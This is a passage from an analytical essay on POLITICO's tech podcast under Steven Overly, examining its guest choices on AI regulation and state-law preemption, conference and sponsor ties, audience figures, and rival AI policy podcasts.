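Governor Tate Reeves of Mississippi discussed the moratorium on 12 June 2025, while the Senate was considering it, but he talked mainly about Mississippi's attempt to attract data centres. POLITICO did not summarise his opinion of the moratorium. He was the only state official among the guests between 24 January and 18 December that year. No state legislator or attorney general appeared in that period, although POLITICO had named the attorneys general as leading opponents of the moratorium.

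People who wanted more regulation also appeared, but to talk about other things. Bengio and Alondra Nelson discussed the Paris summit. Satya Thallam, who worked with the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, discussed Howard Lutnick's plans as commerce secretary, drawing on his time in the first Trump administration. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which also follows Colorado's law, talked about DOGE and government data. In August, the Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam gave his view of the AI Action Plan in an episode mostly about quantum computing.

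Catherine Bracy, head of the advocacy group TechEquity, came closest to answering Andreessen Horowitz directly. In March she argued that venture capital was changing the economy for the worse and had gained influence over Washington. Two weeks later Overly interviewed Katherine Boyle, a co-founder of the firm's American Dynamism practice, at the time of a summit where Vice President Vance spoke. The firm had two guests on the show in under seven weeks.

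The show heard from critics of the industry, but on preemption it heard mostly from one side. The reporters on 11 December may well have explained the states' case, and Overly may have put it to Hammond or Chilson himself. Even so, a reporter's summary is a poor substitute for interviewing an attorney general, who can answer follow-up questions and has a reason to press the argument.

The show had done better in 2024. Besides Rodriguez, it interviewed Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, about loopholes in state AI bills. Some of those bills would have made companies disclose their use of AI in employment or housing decisions, and Politico reported that Consumer Reports wanted legislators to close the loopholes before passing anything. None of the 2025 episodes on state laws included a similar argument for stronger laws from a group with no AI product to sell.

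### What technology companies asked for

Companies asked for quite different things. In August 2023, Google's Kent Walker had just signed a voluntary AI safety pledge at the White House. POLITICO's *What Google wants from Washington on AI* (2023) reports that he wanted the pledge to become a model for the world. Such pledges leave companies most of their freedom.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further a few weeks later, on the day of a Senate forum on AI. According to POLITICO's *What Microsoft's Brad Smith wants from Schumer on AI*, he told Overly which new rules Microsoft wanted Congress to impose and why the rest of a "regulation-averse" industry should support them.

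Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download, was worried about the effects of such rules, much as Perault was worried about small companies. In POLITICO's *The Hugging Face case for open AI* (2023), he defended open models as safe and as a way to stop the largest companies from gaining even more market power.

At least two more Google executives appeared on the podcast. Halimah DeLaine Prado, its general counsel, appeared after the company sued scammers who had used a fake version of its chatbot to spread malware. POLITICO's *Google's general counsel on AI and legal liability* contrasts the company's readiness to protect consumers in court with the unsettled question of its own liability. Karan Bhatia, who ran Google's government affairs, gave a later interview before a meeting of the UN General Assembly and described the regulations the company could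 accept.

In spring 2024, Anthropic's Jack Clark pressed on POLITICO Tech for safety testing. That January, he had told Axios (2024) that government regulation was "essential" because a bad accident or misuse could set the industry back decades.

By November the requests were changing. POLITICO's *What OpenAI wants from Trump* (2024) describes proposals by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, for government investment in data, energy and chips to help the United States keep up with China. Axios (2025) reported the same shift across the leading AI companies, which had once asked for regulation and warned of dangers but now talked about growth. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, had backed Kamala Harris for president but told Overly a week after the election that he supported Trump's plans for deregulation.

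None of the guests between 24 January and 18 December 2025 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The industry's case came mainly from investors and the heads of smaller companies, so it is hard to tell from the podcast whether the large developers had changed their views on regulation or only what they emphasized.

Miriam Vogel led the nonprofit EqualAI, had chaired a national advisory body on AI, and had co-written the book *Governing the Machine*. In her interview on 30 October, she argued that companies' profits from AI depended partly on ground rules that would make the public trust the technology. Companies were spending billions of dollars on AI without knowing how they would earn the money back.

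Perault and Vogel both wanted American AI companies to prosper, so their disagreement is largely about what holds customers and companies back. Rules can increase sales if the main obstacle is distrust, but they reduce sales if it is the cost of complying. Vogel also has to explain why companies wouldn't adopt good rules voluntarily. One answer is that a single careless company can save money while damaging the reputation of all the others, and a law can prevent this when voluntary promises can't.

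Smith made a related case when he returned to the feed on 15 October 2026, this time as a guest on Decoded, in an episode POLITICO called "Microsoft's president warns the White House". His warning was probably close to what he had been saying in public that week. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*, reports that Smith wanted global regulation, with an emergency brake for developers and incident reporting. The next day he urged governments and the industry to "act with urgency" on safety standards, according to *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards* (Digital Journal, 2026).

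In July, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Smith describing the government's approach as "regulation without transparent or complete rules". His criticism went beyond asking Washington to do more. Even a company that wants strict regulation can object to this approach, because it can't prepare for requirements that officials have not written down.

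## How the podcast fits into Washington's technology debate

Microsoft and other large companies have lobbyists in Washington, so they don't need a podcast to reach officials. An interview with Overly was probably more useful to guests from smaller organisations, particularly because POLITICO often used a conversation more than once. Overly recorded some interviews at conferences that officials attended, turned others into newsletter items, and based at least one episode on a conference that POLITICO had organised.

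### Recording at conferences

Senator Todd Young's June 2025 interview about Trump's research cuts took place at the AI+ Expo, a free three-day technology fair in Washington. POLITICO's *The Republican case against Trump's research cuts* (2025) describes it as a live interview. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that wants to strengthen America's competitiveness in AI, organised the expo. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-founded and chairs SCSP. The previous year's expo drew more than 10,000 people from 84 countries.

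The event's organiser, SCSP, named POLITICO as one of seven media partners in *POLITICO, Punchbowl News, AIScoop, Cipher Brief, Foreign Policy, Foreign Affairs* (2025), and SCSP's president thanked the partners for helping to "amplify the exciting conversations" there. SCSP also announced Microsoft and Google as sponsors. Young opposed a policy of his own party's president in the interview, so the setting did not prevent criticism of the government. But technology companies generally welcome federal money for AI research, so an interview on that subject is a poor test of whether Overly would challenge a company at an event it sponsors.

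*Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it* (Goldman, 2025), written after several days in Washington, describes how close the largest AI companies had come to government. The podcast had covered this relationship a year earlier, when Overly interviewed SCSP's chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, the week of the group's 2024 expo. The interview was about the divide between Washington and Silicon Valley and the case for collaboration between industry and government. POLITICO described the mood at the expo as "all smiles."

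Dario Gil, the Energy Department's undersecretary for science, spoke to Overly on stage at the Aspen Cyber Summit in Washington. POLITICO released the 24-minute conversation on 20 November 2025. Gil was looking for ways to meet AI's demand for electricity, including fusion, which is not yet a working power source. He and Overly also discussed competition with China and the future of federal research.

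On the trip to Canada that prompted the podcast to repeat its Bengio interview in June 2024, Overly moderated a panel at a summit hosted by the bank BMO and the consultancy Eurasia Group. The podcast turned the panel into an episode about how the United States and Canada compete and cooperate on AI. All four speakers worked for companies that build AI or invest in it. According to POLITICO, they were executives from OpenAI, IBM and the Canadian AI company Cohere, and a partner at the investment firm Radical Ventures.

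Conferences suited a programme with one host and one producer because they put many busy people in the same building. But this also meant that conference organisers had already chosen much of the programme's guest list. Organisers want speakers who attract sponsors and ticket buyers, which favours officials and executives over people with a grievance against them.

### POLITICO's own summit and newsletters

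Overly was also editorial director of POLITICO Live, the company's events business. On 16 September 2025 he gave the closing remarks at its AI & Tech Summit, where the speakers included White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, and Brendan Carr, chair of the Federal Communications Commission. Two days later he discussed the summit with reporters Brendan Bordelon and Anthony Adragna in an episode of the podcast. POLITICO's *AI, China, and the fight over free speech* (2025) lists as topics Washington's efforts to fend off China and California in AI and the dispute over online speech after the assassination of conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

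The Senate Commerce Committee and the law firm Akin also published accounts of the summit. The Senate committee's *We Must Do Both* collected what Cruz, the committee's chairman, had said at the POLITICO and Axios summits that week. He promoted his SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let companies ask regulators for exceptions to existing rules, and said that losing the AI race to China would be "devastating for global values". Akin's lobbyist Reggie Babin had earlier explained the Senate AI roadmap on the podcast. The firm's *Politico AI/Tech Summit* (2025), an entry in its tracker of AI law, highlighted Krishnan's statement that the federal government did not want California setting AI rules for the whole country, and Cruz's suggestion that a ten-year moratorium on state laws was still possible.

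The committee and Akin both used what officials had said on stage, not the podcast, and the committee linked to a video of the event. People who followed the moratorium professionally could get the news from Akin on the day of the summit, before Overly's episode came out. The episode offered two reporters' judgement of which remarks mattered.

Interviews could also reach a second audience through newsletters. Overly sometimes conducted interviews for "The Future in Five Questions", a regular feature in POLITICO's Digital Future Daily. In July 2024, for example, Overly interviewed Elizabeth Kelly, who headed the office that the Commerce Department had set up to help carry out Biden's executive order on AI (*5 questions for the AI Safety Institute's Elizabeth Kelly*, Overly, 2024).

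The edition with Vilas Dhar, head of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, appeared in July 2025, the same week as his podcast interview, and told readers where to hear it. POLITICO's *5 Questions for Vilas Dhar* is edited and condensed, but it gives his answers in his own words, which the show notes do not. Asked what technology was overhyped, he chose "agentic AI", the industry's term for systems that carry out tasks on their own. He said developers do not yet know how to control what these systems will do. He also objected to confusing the systems' autonomy with human agency, a person's ability to act on their own view of what is just.

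Dhar told POLITICO he had been surprised that year by how quickly the conversation had moved from existential risk, security and regulation to practical uses of AI. He called this "a massively good thing" because people close to a problem were now building their own solutions. The same change had alarmed Bengio in February. Dhar's answer is hard to reconcile with his remark about control. If developers can't predict what autonomous systems will do, wider use is a reason to pay more attention to the dangers, unless people mostly choose tools too limited to cause serious harm.

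### How many people listened

There seems to be no public download figure for POLITICO Tech, though the podcast directory Rephonic sells listener estimates to subscribers. In *Why audio and video is ‘big part’ of Politico growth strategy*, Brooker (2026) reports that POLITICO does not share combined listening figures for its Playbook podcasts, but that the new Brussels edition had about 15,000 listeners per episode. That number is a poor guide to POLITICO Tech's audience because the Brussels podcast grew out of a newsletter with more than 150,000 subscribers.

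In October 2026 Pod Engine counted 388 ratings for the feed on Apple Podcasts in the United States, with an average of 4.2 out of 5, and 170 on Spotify, with an average of 4.4. These are counts of ratings, not listeners, and some may be for POLITICO Dispatch, which used the same feed. Chartable listed 414 ratings in November 2024 and Rephonic listed 599 in May 2026, but directories don't all cover the same platforms, so the difference isn't evidence of growth.

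Chart positions rank a show against its competitors but do not measure how many people listened. According to My Podcast Data, POLITICO Tech was 26th among technology news podcasts on Apple's American chart on 1 August 2025 and 27th the next day. Over the same two days, it rose from 76th to 24th in France and from 92nd to 32nd in Germany. A few extra listeners can probably move a show a long way on the smaller national charts. Rephonic's May 2026 page listed POLITICO Tech at 72nd in the United States, five months after Overly's last episode.

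For a policy podcast, listeners' jobs may matter more than their number, since a few hundred congressional aides could do more with an interview than a hundred thousand people who don't help write laws. Ben Reininga, who runs POLITICO's audio and video, told Brooker that a "very specific insider tone" helped the Playbook podcasts succeed, and said that a senior European minister listened to the Brussels one while brushing her teeth. POLITICO Tech had a similar tone, but there is no comparable public evidence about who listened to it.

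### Who cited the interviews

There is evidence of only a few organisations outside POLITICO citing an episode, and no clear case of a legislator or agency using one to support a policy. The best example is MIRI, Malo Bourgon's research institute, whose list of noteworthy media appearances includes an 18-minute POLITICO Tech interview with Bourgon titled "'Humans are not some peak of cognitive ability': The existential risks of AI".

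MIRI gives December 2023 as the date of both the interview and the Senate forum on AI risk that Bourgon attended, so the episode POLITICO released in June 2024 must have been a second interview or a repeat. MIRI stars the items it expects readers to find most useful, including Bourgon's written statement to the senators but not the podcast. The senators already had his proposals on paper, so the interview was more useful for reaching people who had not been at the forum.

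Dhar's foundation posted the full text of his newsletter interview on its website, under "In the News", and MIRI likewise publicised its own leader's appearance. This shows that guests valued the coverage, but not that it persuaded anyone. The lack of citations is weak evidence that the show had no influence, since an aide who gets an idea from a podcast has no reason to say so in a bill or a speech.

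### Sponsors and access

POLITICO Tech needed officials and executives to accept its invitations, and POLITICO earns part of its income from companies with business before those officials. Even without instruction from a sponsor, a host in that position could come to prefer guests and questions unlikely to offend officials or companies.

The available show notes for the podcast include a standard link about advertising choices but do not name a sponsor. But Cisco, which makes networking equipment, sponsored the newsletter that included Elizabeth Kelly's interview. At the September 2025 summit, POLITICO journalists questioned the officials, while Cally Baute, POLITICO's chief commercial officer, hosted sessions with Salesforce and with CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group. The agenda from POLITICO (2025) lists Baute's sessions separately as "Executive Insights", which suggests that they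 were sponsors' sessions.

Keeping reporters out of those sessions spares them from interviewing a client, but it does less to limit clients' access to officials. CTIA's president, Ajit Pai, spoke at the same event as Carr, the current chair of the FCC. Pai used to chair the commission, which regulates the companies CTIA represents.

Critics on the left and right have attacked this way of paying for journalism. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs, in *The Corruption of Politico*, accuses POLITICO of disguising companies' sponsored content as journalism. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Growing Advertising Model Puts Reporters and Lawmakers at the Center* is mainly about Axios, which held 64 sponsored conversations in one year with 59 members of Congress and federal officials. The article also names POLITICO among the outlets that run similar events.

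*How the Beltway Media Machine Works*, published in the conservative Claremont Institute's The American Mind, reports that Anthropic sponsored POLITICO's Playbook newsletter in March 2026, just after the company's talks with the Pentagon broke down. The advertisements were mostly about children, learning and the efficiency of Anthropic's model Claude. The writer thinks they were meant to buy goodwill among powerful readers. An unnamed journalist who had worked at a Washington outlet told the writer that such financial ties create "an institutional alignment with corporate interests", even when individual stories are not biased.

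The American Mind argues that a company can pay for a breakfast about internet safety and spend the morning with journalists and officials, an opportunity that parents who believe the company failed to protect their child usually don't have. This argument does not depend on the company paying for a favourable story. It is a plausible account of who gets heard, but an anonymous opinion about POLITICO as a whole does not establish that a sponsor influenced Overly's interviews.

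The podcast often gave time to critics of companies and of government. In March 2024, Bordelon explained how Intel's lobbying had won it federal support worth up to $44.5 billion. That August, Sarah Roberts, a UCLA professor and former Twitter researcher, discussed Elon Musk's control of the platform and his influence in politics. Other critics on the podcast included Meredith Whittaker, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Anne Marshall.

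These episodes make it hard to argue that sponsors kept hostile voices off the show. They answer the complaint about insiders less well, because a professor, a former White House adviser and the president of a well-known foundation all already have some standing in the debate. The show did occasionally discuss people without that standing. After someone hacked his mother's Facebook account, Overly discussed such scams with John Breyault of the National Consumers League, a consumer advocacy group. POLITICO noted that victims can suffer serious financial and emotional harm.

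Some listeners suspected political bias. One reviewer on Rephonic called the show "a thinly veiled campaign ad for Kamala Harris" during the 2024 election season. That August, Overly had interviewed a founder of the group Tech4Kamala at the Democratic convention, but he also interviewed Republicans regularly. Another reviewer listened to the podcast as part of a morning routine but thought it might cover AI too much.

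Overly and Miriam Vogel of EqualAI interviewed each other within a month. On 1 October 2025, Vogel (2025), in *AI Literacy Series Ep. 13*, an episode of her podcast In AI We Trust?, talked to Overly for 41 minutes about his reporting, POLITICO's recent summit and, according to EqualAI, how to include more people in conversations about AI. On 30 October she was the guest on POLITICO Tech, where she discussed her new book. Each had an obvious reason to invite the other, and nothing suggests they agreed to trade appearances, but the two interviews give some idea of how few people were involved in Washington's discussion of AI policy.

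Overly was a guest on Penta's *Mapping AI's impact with POLITICO's Steven Overly*, where he and two employees of a consulting firm predicted how Congress would regulate AI and how industry would respond. Earlier, in April 2024, he invited the media consultant Tammy Haddad to talk about her Washington AI Network and the parties around the White House Correspondents' Dinner. POLITICO wrote then that the capital's fascination with AI had spread to salon dinners and embassy receptions.

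### Two other AI podcasts

The AI Policy Podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is for people who want more detail. Its host, Aalok Mehta, runs the think tank's AI centre. He promises an episode every two weeks but released ten between 9 July and 3 September 2026. Some were discussions of the news with colleagues, while others had outside specialists such as Helen Toner of the research centre CSET, who discussed failures to contain AI agents.

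Congressman Jay Obernolte appeared on both programmes. In CSIS's *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation*, he gets to the competing approaches to regulation after more than 16 minutes and the preemption of state laws after more than 40. Overly's interviews usually lasted about half that time, so he had to get to the dispute much sooner and skip most of the background. The shorter format suits a listener who needs to know a politician's position by the end of a commute, while CSIS's is more useful to someone who has to draft or comment on a bill.

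NPR, the American public radio network, has aimed its AI show Machine Gods at a wider public. *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR for new AI show* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reported in September that the two journalists, former hosts of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, would launch it in October. They planned two video episodes a week, one for interviews and one for news and analysis, covering AI at home and at work as well as in government. Roose said they were neither "doomers", who expect catastrophe from AI, nor "accelerationists", who want to build it as fast as possible.

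Roose and Newton own Hard Fork, while NPR distributes it and sells the advertising. The two men want some of POLITICO's audience. Newton said they chose NPR partly for its radio reach among people involved in Washington policy and lawmaking. Rephonic lists Hard Fork among the podcasts that share listeners with POLITICO Tech.
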